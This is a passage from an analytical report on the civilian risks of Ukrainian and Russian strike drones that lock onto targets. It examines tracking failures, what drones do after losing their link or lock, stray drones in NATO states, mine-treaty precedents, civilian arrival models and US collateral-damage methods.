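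Smoke, dust and trees hide the target altogether. If it is hidden only briefly, software can use its earlier movement to estimate where it should reappear. This works for a vehicle that keeps the same speed and direction, but less well if the driver hears the drone and brakes or turns. The longer the target stays hidden, the larger the area it could be in, and the more other objects that area will contain.

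When two similar vehicles cross, the lock can switch from one to the other. The nearer vehicle briefly hides the other, and the software then has to identify which of the two it was following. If they have the same outline and colour, it has to rely almost entirely on their motion. This could easily happen on a supply road, where an army may use the same makes of truck as civilian hauliers.

Low light removes colour and edges, so a dark vehicle may be hard to tell from its shadow. Shumlianskyi reports that Hornets carry daytime cameras but have attacked at dusk, so some may have cameras better suited to poor light. Russian reports from early spring 2026 also mentioned trials of a thermal camera, which would help in the dark, but a recently parked civilian car would also show up as warm.

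A decoy is a different problem, because the tracking can work perfectly. If an operator marks a plywood rocket launcher, the drone will follow it until impact. Software that recognises classes of target might reject a crude copy, but it might also offer the operator a good one as a priority target. The danger to people nearby depends heavily on where the decoy stands, and whoever placed it chose that location.

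The drone can also keep its lock and still miss. Shumlianskyi mentions reports of Hornets that missed because the automatic dive did not account for small obstacles, or because the software limited how sharply the drone could turn. Keeping a truck in the centre of the picture does not steer the drone round a cable or branch in between. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 failed in a similar way when it did not get round a building near the petrol station, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports. It may have had the right target by its makers' standards but no safe path to it, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook people for a target.

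### What tracking research can say about error rates

Computer-vision researchers test trackers on videos in which people have drawn a box around the target in every frame. They compare the tracker's box with the hand-drawn one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for a complete miss to 1 for a perfect match.

In *LaSOT*, Fan, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2019) assembled 1,400 videos in which targets often disappear and return. The best tracker they tested scored about 40%, roughly its average overlap with the true box around the target. Trackers have since improved, and Ye, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported about 71% on the same collection in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking*.

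We can't infer how many drones would miss from the newer tracker's average overlap of 71%. A box that overlaps the truck by 71% in every frame is easily good enough to steer by. But a tracker could reach the same average by following the truck almost perfectly for three quarters of the time and something else for the rest, which would be disastrous if it was following something else just before impact.

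The LaSOT videos average more than 2,500 frames, or well over a minute at ordinary frame rates, so their length makes them harder for a tracker than a ten-second dive. Combat is harder in other ways, because targets may hide from the tracker and a cheap drone carries a smaller computer than researchers can use. A tracking error also doesn't change the next frame of a recorded video, but in flight it turns the drone towards the wrong point and may push the real target out of view. For this reason, *A Benchmark and Simulator for UAV Tracking* (Mueller, Smith and Ghanem, 2016) introduced a simulator in which the tracker steers the aircraft. The kinds of failure found in such research probably also occur in combat, but the percentages can't be assumed to hold there.

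Whatever the true failure rate is, a lock is more likely to fail the longer it has to hold. If locks had a constant 1% chance of failing each second, about 5% would fail within five seconds, 17% within eighteen seconds and 45% within a minute. The real risk isn't constant, because the target grows clearer as the drone approaches. But makers have advertised longer and longer lock ranges, and each extra second of flight gives smoke, trees or another vehicle more chance to interfere.

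### Failures in combat

The best-known failure appears in footage published in late January 2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War, it shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last minute and hitting a pile of debris. The lock seems to have moved to the background, but the video alone cannot establish the cause. The following month, Western experts were asking how automated the Lancet was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. If a person was still steering, the miss is weak evidence about the software. Even if the software was at fault, Russia has had more than two years to change that early system.

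No equally clear evidence from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The reports of missed dives are second-hand and include no numbers. Shumlianskyi also relays accounts of Hornets that changed target during an attack and hit infantry, and he suggests that mobile air-defence teams may be on the drone's list of priority targets. Alternatively, an operator with a working link might have chosen the soldiers, or the software might have lost track of a vehicle and accepted a new match. An observer on the ground could not tell which of these had happened.

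Russian state media have made a much stronger claim. Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, begins by stating that Hornets use AI to aim at civilian sites and buses. The article's only source, Dmitry Kuzyakin, who runs a Russian drone design centre, is more cautious. He says a Hornet could hit a civilian bus because nobody knows what the machine-vision system might do, and he names no incident. That risk exists for any drone that chooses among objects, but the interview is not evidence that a Hornet has hit a bus.

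The shortage of documented cases is weak evidence of reliability, because the failures that matter here happen after the video has stopped. Even a low failure rate would affect many drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance. If 5,000 of those drones reached a lock and 2% then lost it, 100 drones, or about one a day, would carry live warheads towards something other than their targets.

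### What the drone does after loss of lock

In public descriptions, makers promise that the drone will carry on to the target when the link fails, but they rarely mention what it will do if it also loses the target. It could hold its last heading, search for the same object, switch to another of the same class, climb away or detonate.

Outsiders can establish little about drones like the Hornet, whose maker, Perennial Autonomy, does not publish even general specifications. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes an operator who only approves targets that the drone has designated. But in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the drone's partial AI guidance lets it select a target independently once it is over Russian territory.

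Both descriptions could be accurate. The software may be able to select targets on its own while Ukrainian units require a person's approval, as an officer of the First Corps Azov has said his corps does. No public account seems to settle whether that requirement still has any effect after the link is lost. If an operator approves an attack on one truck and the drone loses track of it during the dive, the approval might cover only that truck, or the software might treat it as permission to attack another.

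According to Shumlianskyi, the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode that differs between versions, so its designers have planned for flights that should not end on a target. He does not say what triggers it. A timer, a low battery, loss of the link and loss of lock are all plausible, and they would produce very different results on a road with civilian traffic. Bode and Watts also found too little public data on loitering munitions in general to judge how much control operators really have. They urged states to release more technical detail, including how they train operators.

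## What harm can a drone do if it does not continue?

A drone that breaks off its attack still has to come down somewhere. If it self-destructs, it scatters fragments over whatever lies below. If it drops to the ground, its warhead may explode on landing or stay live, and even a disarmed warhead leaves explosives that someone has to clear. If it diverts to an empty area, it has to navigate there without the control link, and the area must still be empty when it arrives. A drone that returns or circles keeps its warhead in the air, but only until its battery or fuel runs out.

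### Self-destruct

The main advantage of self-destruction is that, if all the explosive detonates, nobody can find it later and set it off. The danger to people below depends heavily on the drone's height. If a hypothetical warhead with an effect radius of 30 metres detonates 40 metres above a street, people directly underneath are outside that radius. If it detonates at 18 metres, everyone within 24 metres of the point below the drone is inside it. Real warheads do not throw fragments equally in every direction, and some fragments can injure people beyond the effect radius. Falling debris from the drone can also hit people below.

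In the terminal phase, a drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour and an angle of 45 degrees loses about 40 metres of height each second. If the link fails when the drone is 100 metres up, and the software waits two seconds in case the link returns, the drone will then be about 20 metres above the ground and 20 metres short of its target. Anyone standing at the target would be just inside the 30-metre effect radius, so self-destruction could injure the same people as continuing, and might leave the target intact.

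Early in the flight, the drone's own crew and the troops it passes over are most at risk. Jammers along the front line can cut the link soon after launch. Designers could keep the self-destruct inactive until the drone is well clear of these people, but the drone would then need a different default response to a lost link for the first part of the flight. The Blaze interceptor self-destructs when it loses its link, but it attacks targets in the air and may have plenty of height to spare, unlike a drone diving at a truck.

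The enemy can also influence where the drone explodes, because jamming triggers the explosion. A jammer in a village could make drones explode above the village. Bode and Watts count inattention to wide-area effects among their three main concerns about loitering munitions. A self-destruct default adds to that concern because it can cause explosions over places that no operator has looked at.

### Drop

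When a drone's motors stop in flight, it keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance, a drone flying level at 120 kilometres an hour, 50 metres above the ground, would fall for about three seconds and land 105 metres further on. Air resistance shortens that distance for a drone with rotors, while wings can lengthen it. A drone that drops in the last seconds of an attack may therefore still land close to its target, and if its warhead is live, the result is much like continuing the attack with worse aim.

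Before FPV drones had target lock, they often fell to the ground when jammed. Telishevska, in *Ukraine is testing FPV drones using artificial intelligence*, relays a Washington Post reporter's account of an early test. A drone carrying a bomb lost contact under jamming but, instead of falling, sped up towards its target and destroyed it.

A live warhead that reaches the ground may explode in a place nobody chose. It may also fail to explode if the ground is soft or it lands at an odd angle, leaving unexploded ordnance that stays dangerous until somebody clears it. A Ukrainian drone that crashed in Finland on 29 March 2026 carried an unexploded warhead, according to police statements reported in *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026), from the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

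Self-neutralisation would make such a warhead much less dangerous to whoever found it, but the explosive would still be there. It could burn, or somebody could remove and reuse it. The falling drone can also injure people by hitting them.

A disarmed drone that drops may spare lives but still force people out of their homes, because emergency services usually can't tell from a distance whether its warhead is disarmed, or whether it has one at all. *Drone crashes near home in Romania's Vrancea County* (Popescu, 2026) describes a crash in the village of Ciușlea on 24 August 2026. Residents within about 300 metres had to leave their homes temporarily, and the defence ministry later said that the drone carried no explosive. In late May, authorities in north-western Romania had secured the area around another drone without a charge, according to Golubkova (2026), in *Two injured as drone hits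 Romanian apartment building close to Ukraine border*.

Romania's official figures show how hard it is to estimate the danger from crashed drones. In April 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Cristian Popovici, said the country had recorded 44 finds of drones or drone debris, none with explosives on board, according to Mediafax's *MApN, după incidentul cu drone*. If one stray drone in fifty carried explosives, a fair sample of 44 whole drones would still have about a 40% chance of containing none, and many of the finds were only fragments. i24NEWS's *Russian drone hits Romanian apartment building, injuring two* put the count at 47 by 29 May, including 12 from 2026. That day a drone with a 30-kilogram warhead exploded against an apartment building in Galați.

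### Divert

To divert, a drone has to know where it is, have a suitable place within reach, and have enough time to turn. The drone in the hypothetical attack on a truck had twenty seconds of flight left when its link failed, which might be enough to reach a field beside the road. With two seconds left, it would probably hit the truck or something close to it whatever its software did.

Jamming often affects satellite navigation as well as the control link. Spoofing, which transmits false satellite signals, can make a drone steer accurately towards the wrong place. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours in March 2026, and that officials and analysts named jamming and spoofing as a likely cause. Some of those drones' targets in Russia were up to 1,000 kilometres from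 Ukraine, and small errors can grow over such long flights. A drone flying one degree off course ends up about 17 kilometres from its destination after 1,000 kilometres, but only 35 metres away after two kilometres.

A nearby diversion site is easier to navigate to, but near the front it may have soldiers or residents in it, even if it was empty when last checked. In August 2025 a farmer in Tartu County, Estonia, found a crashed Ukrainian drone and a blast crater in his field, according to Infostart's *Háborús rémület Észtországban, ukrán drón zuhant le* (2025). A crew looking at a map could easily have marked that field as safe.

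Lakes and forests usually have fewer people in them. In March 2026, Finland's border guard found a drone on a frozen lake near the Russian border and said it posed no danger to the public. But a warhead in a remote place may lie there for a long time. Estonians discovered drone debris near Aakre on 24 August 2026, and the defence minister, Martin Herem, said nobody knew when the drone had crashed, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). If drones were set to divert by default, somebody would need to record where they were meant to go and, when possible, search there.

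Planners can get some of the same benefit by choosing a safer route. On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Antena 3's *Drona ucraineană doborâtă de un pilot român arată o nouă problemă* reports that Estonia's defence minister at the time, Hanno Pevkur, told Ukraine to send its drones as far as possible from NATO territory. A route over empty land reduces the danger from every default during the approach, but it does not protect people near the target. With such a route, the drone does not have to work out where it is after the link fails.

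### Return or circle

A returning drone has the same navigation problem as one that diverts, and it carries a live warhead towards its own side. Troops under its path may not know whose drone it is and may shoot it down. If it reaches its crew, somebody has to approach an armed munition that has already deviated from its plan. Disarming the warhead first would reduce that danger, but only if the mechanism works and the crew can tell that it has.

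Many link losses are short, so a drone that circles can give its pilot time to regain the picture and either finish the attack or order a wave-off. Circling works best outside the jammed area, but the jammer is often on the target, and an enemy may keep it running. If the link stays down, the drone has used battery or fuel it could have used to divert. If it searches for a target while it waits, as Beskrestnov says the Shahed does, it can also carry out an attack that no person chose. Bode and Watts recommend limits on how long loitering munitions may operate and over what area. A drone that circles until its fuel runs out would need at least those limits.

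People on the ground also cannot count on shooting such a drone down safely. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026) explains that Romania passed a law in 2025 letting its army do so as a last resort, but has remained cautious because of the risk to populated areas. Popovici said in HotNews.ro's *Una din drone a scăpat din acest roi, lovind o proprietate* that in peacetime the army could not fire if there were signs that the result might be worse. Herem similarly said in ERR's *Ukraina droone on Eesti õhuruumi sisenenud 39* that anti-aircraft guns may not fire in certain directions because everything sent into the air eventually comes down.

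### Where stray drones have come down

Most documented cases of stray drones involve long-range drones on programmed routes, and officials usually suspect interference with satellite navigation, not the loss of a control link. These cases show what a stray drone can hit, but not how often an FPV with target lock would stray and hit something else.

Stray drones have also had political effects. Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, announced her resignation on 14 May 2026 in a crisis set off by a drone crash near an oil storage site, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). The Russian drones that hit Galați caused more direct harm. The first, in April, flew low over Romania for about four minutes before it hit a workshop and a power pole, according to Adevărul's *Cum a ajuns drona rusească să lovească o gospodărie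 din Galați*. The authorities planned to detonate the remains under controlled conditions and to evacuate people along the transport route. The second, on 29 May, injured a woman and her 14-year-old son, as Mediafax's *Radu Miruță, avertisment după incidentul cu drona din Galați* reports. About 70 people had to leave the building.

| Date | Place | What happened | Casualties | Who blamed jamming | Source |
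|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2025 | Tartu County, Estonia | Ukrainian drone exploded in a field | None reported | Head of Estonia's security service, as a possibility | Infostart |
| 23 March 2026 | Varėna district, Lithuania | Ukrainian drone crashed after crossing Belarus | None reported | Officials and analysts, as a likely cause | Military Times |
| 25 March 2026 | Krāslava region, Latvia | Drone entered from Russia and detonated | None reported | A senior Latvian officer, as one of two explanations | Military Times |
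| 25 March 2026 | Auvere, Estonia | Ukrainian drone hit a power station chimney | None | Officials and analysts, as a likely cause | Military Times |
| 29 March 2026 | Near Kouvola, Finland | Two drones crashed, at least one of them Ukrainian | None reported | Ukrainian officials, for such incidents in general | Kyiv Independent |
| 25 April 2026 | Galați, Romania | Russian drone hit a workshop and a power pole | None | No such claim reported | Adevărul |
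| May 2026 | Rēzekne, Latvia | Ukrainian drone crashed near an oil storage site | None reported | Ukrainian officials | Kyiv Independent |
| 29 May 2026 | Galați, Romania | Russian drone exploded against an apartment building | Two injured | No such claim reported | Los Angeles Times |

The only injuries in the table come from a crash that nobody seems to have blamed on jamming. Beskrestnov did link jamming to the much deadlier attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026, though without public evidence from the wreckage.

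Officials also disagree about whether Russia meant to send Ukrainian drones into neighbouring countries. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry told the Kyiv Independent that Russia did, and Lithuania's foreign minister has said the same. Both governments have a clear interest in blaming Russia. Western officials quoted after the March crashes called them accidents, and the drones may have flown into interference protecting Russian ports.

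Herem was less sure that jamming was the cause. His list of possible causes included mistakes in a drone's settings, technical faults and Russian air defence, whether electronic or with weapons. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on 11 November 2026, and that people in all three countries received alerts to take shelter. One drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia. Herem said nobody could give a substantiated reason for its change of course.

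He also gave the only figures from which we can roughly estimate how often drones stray into Estonia. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia during the year. Thirty-nine entered Estonian airspace, and six came down there, including the one that the F-16 destroyed. If "thousands" meant 2,000, about 2% crossed the border and 0.3% came down in Estonia. More may have crossed, because Estonian radars detect aircraft below 100 metres only intermittently. The figures also exclude drones that went off course and crashed in Russia.

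### Older rules for weapons that nobody controls

States agreed as early as 1907, in Hague Convention VIII, that sea mines and torpedoes should become harmless once their users could no longer control them. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless "one hour at most" after their user loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

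*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an academic article, finds that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and covers only automatic contact mines, not modern mines that a ship can set off without touching them. The article still concludes that the treaty influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

Of these weapons, a torpedo is the closest to a strike drone, because it moves towards a target and can miss. But a disarmed drone may still fall on somebody's roof, whereas a torpedo ends up in the water. The one-hour limit for drifting mines would not help either, because a small drone's flight usually lasts less than an hour.

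The rules for land mines are more exact. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) distinguishes three mechanisms:

- Self-destruction destroys the munition automatically.
- Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable.
- Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

The protocol's Technical Annex limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and for other anti-personnel mines outside marked areas. They must be designed so that "no more than 10% of activated mines will fail to self-destruct within ...". Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature so that, with both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. The protocol has been in force since 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions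 or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

The requirement is looser for scattered mines meant for vehicles, which need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The annex gives no failure rate for them.

Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, reproduced in British law as the *definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), excludes a weapon from the definition of a cluster munition, and therefore from the ban, if it meets five conditions. The weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The exclusion sets no failure rate, but it is relevant to target lock because even a submunition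 that can find a single target must have two safeguards in case it fails to explode.

None of these rules was written for a strike drone. Amended Protocol II, for instance, defines a mine as a munition designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. A drone that crashes without exploding may be just as dangerous to touch, but its designers did not intend it to be set off that way.

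The precedents show that states have been willing to require that weapons be designed to become harmless and, for some mines, to set numerical standards for this. An army could similarly limit how many of its dropped drones may still have live warheads after landing. Such a limit would help with the danger on the ground but not with the danger during the fall, which doesn't arise with mines that become inert where they lie.

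### Why a safety mechanism can fail

The mine rules require a back-up because self-destruction will sometimes fail. If 100 of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, they just meet the 10% limit. If none of those 100 explodes later, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of them to meet the limit of one working mine in 1,000 after 120 days.

A safety mechanism can fail to act when needed, or it can trigger by mistake. On a drone, a mistaken trigger might cause an explosion near the crew or disarm the warhead during a valid attack. Making the mechanism harder to trigger reduces those accidents but makes it more likely to do nothing when the link really has gone. A brief loss of signal can at first look the same as a permanent one, so even a mechanism that works perfectly may respond to the wrong event.

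Adding a second mechanism helps most if the two fail for different reasons. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. If the same hard landing or loss of power disables both, they could still both fail 10% of the time.

Self-deactivation avoids part of this problem because it relies on something running out, such as a battery, so nothing has to switch on at the right moment. But it takes time, and it leaves the explosive in place. A mine may have 30 days to destroy itself and 120 days for its back-up to take effect, whereas a drone that drops from 50 metres has about three seconds to disarm its warhead before it lands. A battery that runs flat weeks later may protect a farmer who finds the drone, but it is too late to protect people who were nearby when the drone fell.

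## How does civilian movement change the risk after the operator loses sight?

After the operator loses sight, civilians can end up in danger in two ways. They can walk or drive up to a stationary target, or a moving target can lead the drone to them. The first risk is small in most places if the target is a parked truck ten seconds away. The second can be much larger, because a slow drone may need more than a minute to catch a moving truck and may hit it over a kilometre from anything the operator saw.

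### People who come to a parked target

Attacks on parked targets can happen where people live. TWZ describes an early video of an FPV drone striking a car parked beside a road in a town or village, which the fundraiser Serhii Sternenko presented as an automated attack. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers advertise 18 of them for use in populated areas.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the chance that someone enters the effect radius before impact. Suppose nobody is inside the radius when the operator last sees the target, and people then enter at random, independently of each other, at an average rate r. The chance that at least one person enters within time t is 1 − e^(−rt). If one person arrives every five minutes on average, r is 1/300 per second, and the chance over ten seconds is about 3%.

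The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 450 metres in 22.5 seconds.

| Average time between arrivals | After 10 seconds | After 22.5 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Five minutes | 3% | 7% | 18% | 86% |
| 30 seconds | 28% | 53% | 86% | Almost 100% |

When the chance that a civilian arrives is small, doubling the time without a picture roughly doubles it. But arrival rates vary far more than flight times do. The busiest place in the table has 120 times as many arrivals as the quietest, so the choice of street and hour can easily matter more than a few extra seconds of flight.

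If one person arrives every five minutes, the area is quiet. Pedestrians walking in random directions enter a circle at a rate of 2Rvρ, where R is the circle's radius, v is their walking speed and ρ is the number of pedestrians per unit area. With a radius of 30 metres and a speed of 1.4 metres a second, one arrival every five minutes corresponds to about 40 pedestrians per square kilometre. A village might have that many outdoors on an ordinary afternoon, but a town centre would have far more.

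The model counts everyone who enters the circle, including people who leave before the drone arrives. A pedestrian crossing the circle is inside it for 34 seconds on average. If everybody keeps walking, the chance that somebody is inside at impact levels off at about 11% and stays there even after ten minutes. The 86% in the table is a better guide to the danger if people stay, for example to unload the truck or wait for a bus. Over ten seconds the difference hardly matters, because few people who enter have time to leave.

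Real people also don't arrive independently. Vehicles bunch up behind a slow lorry or at a checkpoint, and children leave school all at once. If the same number of pedestrians came in groups of five, a group would appear every 25 minutes, and the chance of an arrival within ten seconds would fall from 3% to 0.7%, but each arrival would put five people in danger. After a first strike, neighbours may run towards the damaged truck to help, so the arrival rate could be much higher for a second drone than the crew observed beforehand.

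The model also omits anyone who was already there but out of sight, in a house or under trees. These people are in danger even while the link works, but losing it ends the operator's chance of noticing them.

### A target that drives on

Suppose the same drone, flying at 20 metres a second, is 450 metres behind a truck that is driving away at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour). The gap closes at five metres a second, so the drone needs 90 seconds to catch up, and in that time the truck travels 1,350 metres. The catch-up time is the gap divided by the difference between the two speeds, so it grows quickly as the truck's speed approaches the drone's.

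| What the truck does | Time to impact | Distance the truck covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the drone at 15 m/s | 13 seconds | 190 metres |
| Stays parked | 22.5 seconds | 0 |
| Drives away at 10 m/s | 45 seconds | 450 metres |
| Drives away at 15 m/s | 90 seconds | 1,350 metres |
| Drives away at 18 m/s | 225 seconds | 4,050 metres |

A faster drone reduces the problem considerably. A Hornet diving at 200 kilometres an hour would catch the truck in the 90-second example in about 11 seconds, after the truck had gone 170 metres. Many long chases would also fail because the battery would run down or the software would lose the truck. If the software had a 1% chance per second of losing its lock, the invented figure used earlier, about 60% of locks would fail within 90 seconds. A drone that lost its lock might then attack another vehicle.

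When a chase does succeed, the drone strikes somewhere other than the place the operator last saw, so an empty road in his last picture is little evidence that nobody will be near the impact. The risk depends on how many people are normally at the new place. With 40 pedestrians per square kilometre scattered at random, the chance that at least one is within 30 metres of a given point is about 11%. With 500 per square kilometre, as there might be in a busy part of a town, it is 76%. A truck can drive from the first kind of place to the second in a minute and a half.

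Ukrainian Hornet drones were hunting supply trucks as far away as occupied Mariupol, about 100 kilometres from the front, Euromaidan Press reports. The First Corps Azov said Russian forces were moving troops and equipment along roads in the city and its outskirts. An operator could mark a truck on an open road outside Mariupol and lose the link before the truck reached the first houses.

A slow drone is also most likely to catch a truck when the truck brakes or stops. Drivers do this at junctions, checkpoints and petrol stations, and in traffic, where other people are likely to be waiting. The drone may therefore catch the truck in a more crowded place than the average point on its route, even if the truck spends most of its journey on an empty road.

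The truck's route is easier to predict than a pedestrian's because the truck will probably stay on the road. Before switching on the lock, a crew with a map can work out which houses, bus stops and crossings it could reach. In the 90-second example, that means checking at least 1,350 metres of road. If there is a turning, they have to check both branches.

A drone that holds its last heading will usually miss a moving truck, but it should come down fairly close to a place the operator was looking at. Software that follows the truck makes a hit more likely, but on a long chase it also makes it much less certain where the drone will hit.

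### Civilians who enter after a weapon is released

The best evidence on how civilian movement changes the risk comes from American air strikes rather than from Ukraine. The journalist Azmat Khan sued the US Defense Department and Central Command to obtain more than 1,300 military assessments of possible civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged a little over 200 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

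In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) found that somebody entered the target frame between firing and impact in more than half of those credible cases. But these cases accounted for only 10% of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged. If they had been exactly half of all cases, the average remaining case would have harmed nine times as many people.

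The difference makes sense because a passer-by is often alone. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), a law article that Khan co-wrote, describes a strike on an Islamic State vehicle in February 2017 that killed a man walking along the road. The following month, shrapnel from a strike on a mortar killed a man pushing a cart nearby. But a strike on a building full of hidden families can kill dozens. At the sites that New York Times reporters visited, failure to detect civilians before the strike was a factor in 37% of credible cases and in nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries.

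The "more than half" figure probably overstates the share of civilian harm cases that involve late arrivals. According to the article, these are the casualties the military is most likely to identify on its own. Strike video shows someone who walks into the frame but not a family under a collapsed roof. We also can't convert the figure into a risk per strike, because Khan's records leave out strikes that led to no report of civilian harm. American aircraft often used much larger warheads than a small drone can carry.

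Civilians are harmed in two main ways, Larry Lewis, who studies civilian harm at CNA, an American research organisation, said in August 2018, according to CNA's page *Larry Lewis*. Either they are near a valid target, or the attacker mistakes them or their property for a target. Civilians who arrive late belong to the first group. But misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to a CNA report from March 2018. In Khan's records, the military found misidentification in only 4% of credible cases, though the Times found it to be a major factor in 17% of the incidents at the sites it visited. The two wars and the counting methods differed, so the share for any other war is hard to guess.

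*Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, by Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), draws on more than 2,000 real cases. CNA (2024) lists the four types of failure its analysts found: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, biased or false assumptions, and failure to look for ways to reduce harm. A jammed link is a breakdown in communication that crews can expect and plan for. If the operator misunderstood the street before he marked the truck, that is a failure of the second type, whether or not the link is later jammed.

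### How American damage estimates treat people passing through

US forces estimate the likely civilian harm before many strikes, using a method that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in an instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). An advance estimate can include people who live or work at a site, but people who pass through are harder to count. American planners have called these people "transients", and two cases in the law article show how that affected their decisions.

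In March 2016, planners were considering a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of West Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby. The military classified them as transients and concluded that bombing at night would put them in less danger. One participant in the planning meeting objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead, and photographs of dead children appeared online soon afterwards.

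In the second case, a strike on a wanted man at a funeral in Mosul killed two civilians. Their presence "could not be predicted to reasonable certainty", according to the later assessment. Two aircraft were watching, but both had zoomed in on the man because he was so important, so neither had a wider view. The assessment recommended adding another surveillance aircraft to watch for people who might enter the area.

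In the first case, the planners wrongly assumed that the children would leave. In the second, the military accepted that it could not have predicted the victims' presence but still found a precaution that might have helped. Target lock on a small drone creates a problem similar to the one in the funeral strike, because the camera points at the target and shows less of the surrounding area as the drone approaches. With a 90-degree field of view, a camera 30 metres from the target would show a strip about 60 metres wide. Any closer, it would not show the full width of the area within a 30-metre effect radius.

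The estimates may also be wrong about the size of the danger area. A strike can set off ammunition or fuel at the target, and these secondary explosions caused nearly a third of the civilian casualties the US military acknowledged in Khan's records. According to the article, the estimates often failed to predict them. Supply trucks may well carry ammunition or fuel. In the pedestrian model, doubling the effect radius from 30 to 60 metres doubles the rate at which people arrive and quadruples the number likely to be inside already. In the quiet village, the chance that somebody is within reach of the explosion at a random moment would rise from 11% to 36%.

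Lewis wrote in a co-authored 2018 study that nobody had ever calibrated the American estimation process with real-world data, Defense Daily reports. The Joint Staff had called for such a check in a 2010 study. Anyone who uses the method for drones with target lock would therefore need to test its predictions against real strikes, especially if the crew cannot see the impact.

### What a wave-off can prevent

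If the advance estimate misses somebody, the operator's last look is the remaining safeguard. In the PBS interview *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis described a drone strike in which civilians were just outside the frame. He said that right before deciding to engage, attackers need to step back and ask whether things have changed. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes using a second drone to look for people passing through the area while the first focuses on delivering the weapon.

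A wave-off lets the operator continue this check after deciding to attack. It works only if the operator notices a problem, decides to stop and sends the command while the drone still has room to turn. Crews of larger aircraft can similarly divert a laser-guided missile. The missile steers towards a laser spot that the crew holds on the target, so if a bus appears, they can move the spot to an empty field and the missile will follow.

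There is little public evidence of how often a late wave-off saves anyone. The clearest Ukrainian example is the NORDA test, in which the pilot twice banked an unarmed drone away from a moving car at the last moment. The test shows that a pilot can take over from the software very late when he expects to and has a good picture. Nobody seems to have published a count of wave-offs in combat. Successful ones would leave no casualties, so they wouldn't appear in records like Khan's.

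If the pilot needs two seconds to notice somebody and react, and the drone needs another two to pull away, then even an alert pilot with a perfect link cannot abort the strike in time to save a person who arrives in the last four seconds. Under the arrival model, with one arrival every five minutes, the chance of that is roughly 1.3%.

If the link fails ten seconds before impact, the pilot can't respond to anyone who arrives during those ten seconds or in the two seconds before the failure. Over those twelve seconds, the chance that someone arrives too late for a wave-off rises from 1.3% to 3.9%. The chance is about 8% if the link fails 22.5 seconds before impact, and about 19% if it fails a minute before. Losing the link in the last two seconds makes no difference in this model, because a wave-off would come too late anyway. Treating every link loss alike therefore ignores most of the variation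 in risk.

These figures overestimate what the pilot can do. Four seconds before impact, a drone flying at 20 metres a second is 80 metres from its target. An adult standing at the target would be about eleven pixels tall in the 1,000-pixel-wide picture from the camera assumed earlier. The pilot would have to recognise those pixels as a person and judge that the person was in danger, possibly while watching other drones. Bode and Watts also warn that people under stress may trust an automated system uncritically, so a pilot who has handed over the steering may watch less carefully than one who is still flying.

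The pilot doesn't need to see as clearly when the target is moving. He can see a truck approaching the edge of a town long before he could recognise anyone in the street, and he may have a minute to break off. Losing the link during a long chase therefore probably increases the risk to civilians more than losing it just before hitting a parked truck, even though crews may think of both as the same fault.

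The pilot also gets his best view of the target in the last seconds, when it looks much larger than it did when he marked it. If he marked a farmer's truck by mistake, he may only then see that it is carrying hay. Since misidentification caused so many civilian casualties in Afghanistan, being able to correct such a mistake could matter more than being able to spot someone who has just arrived.

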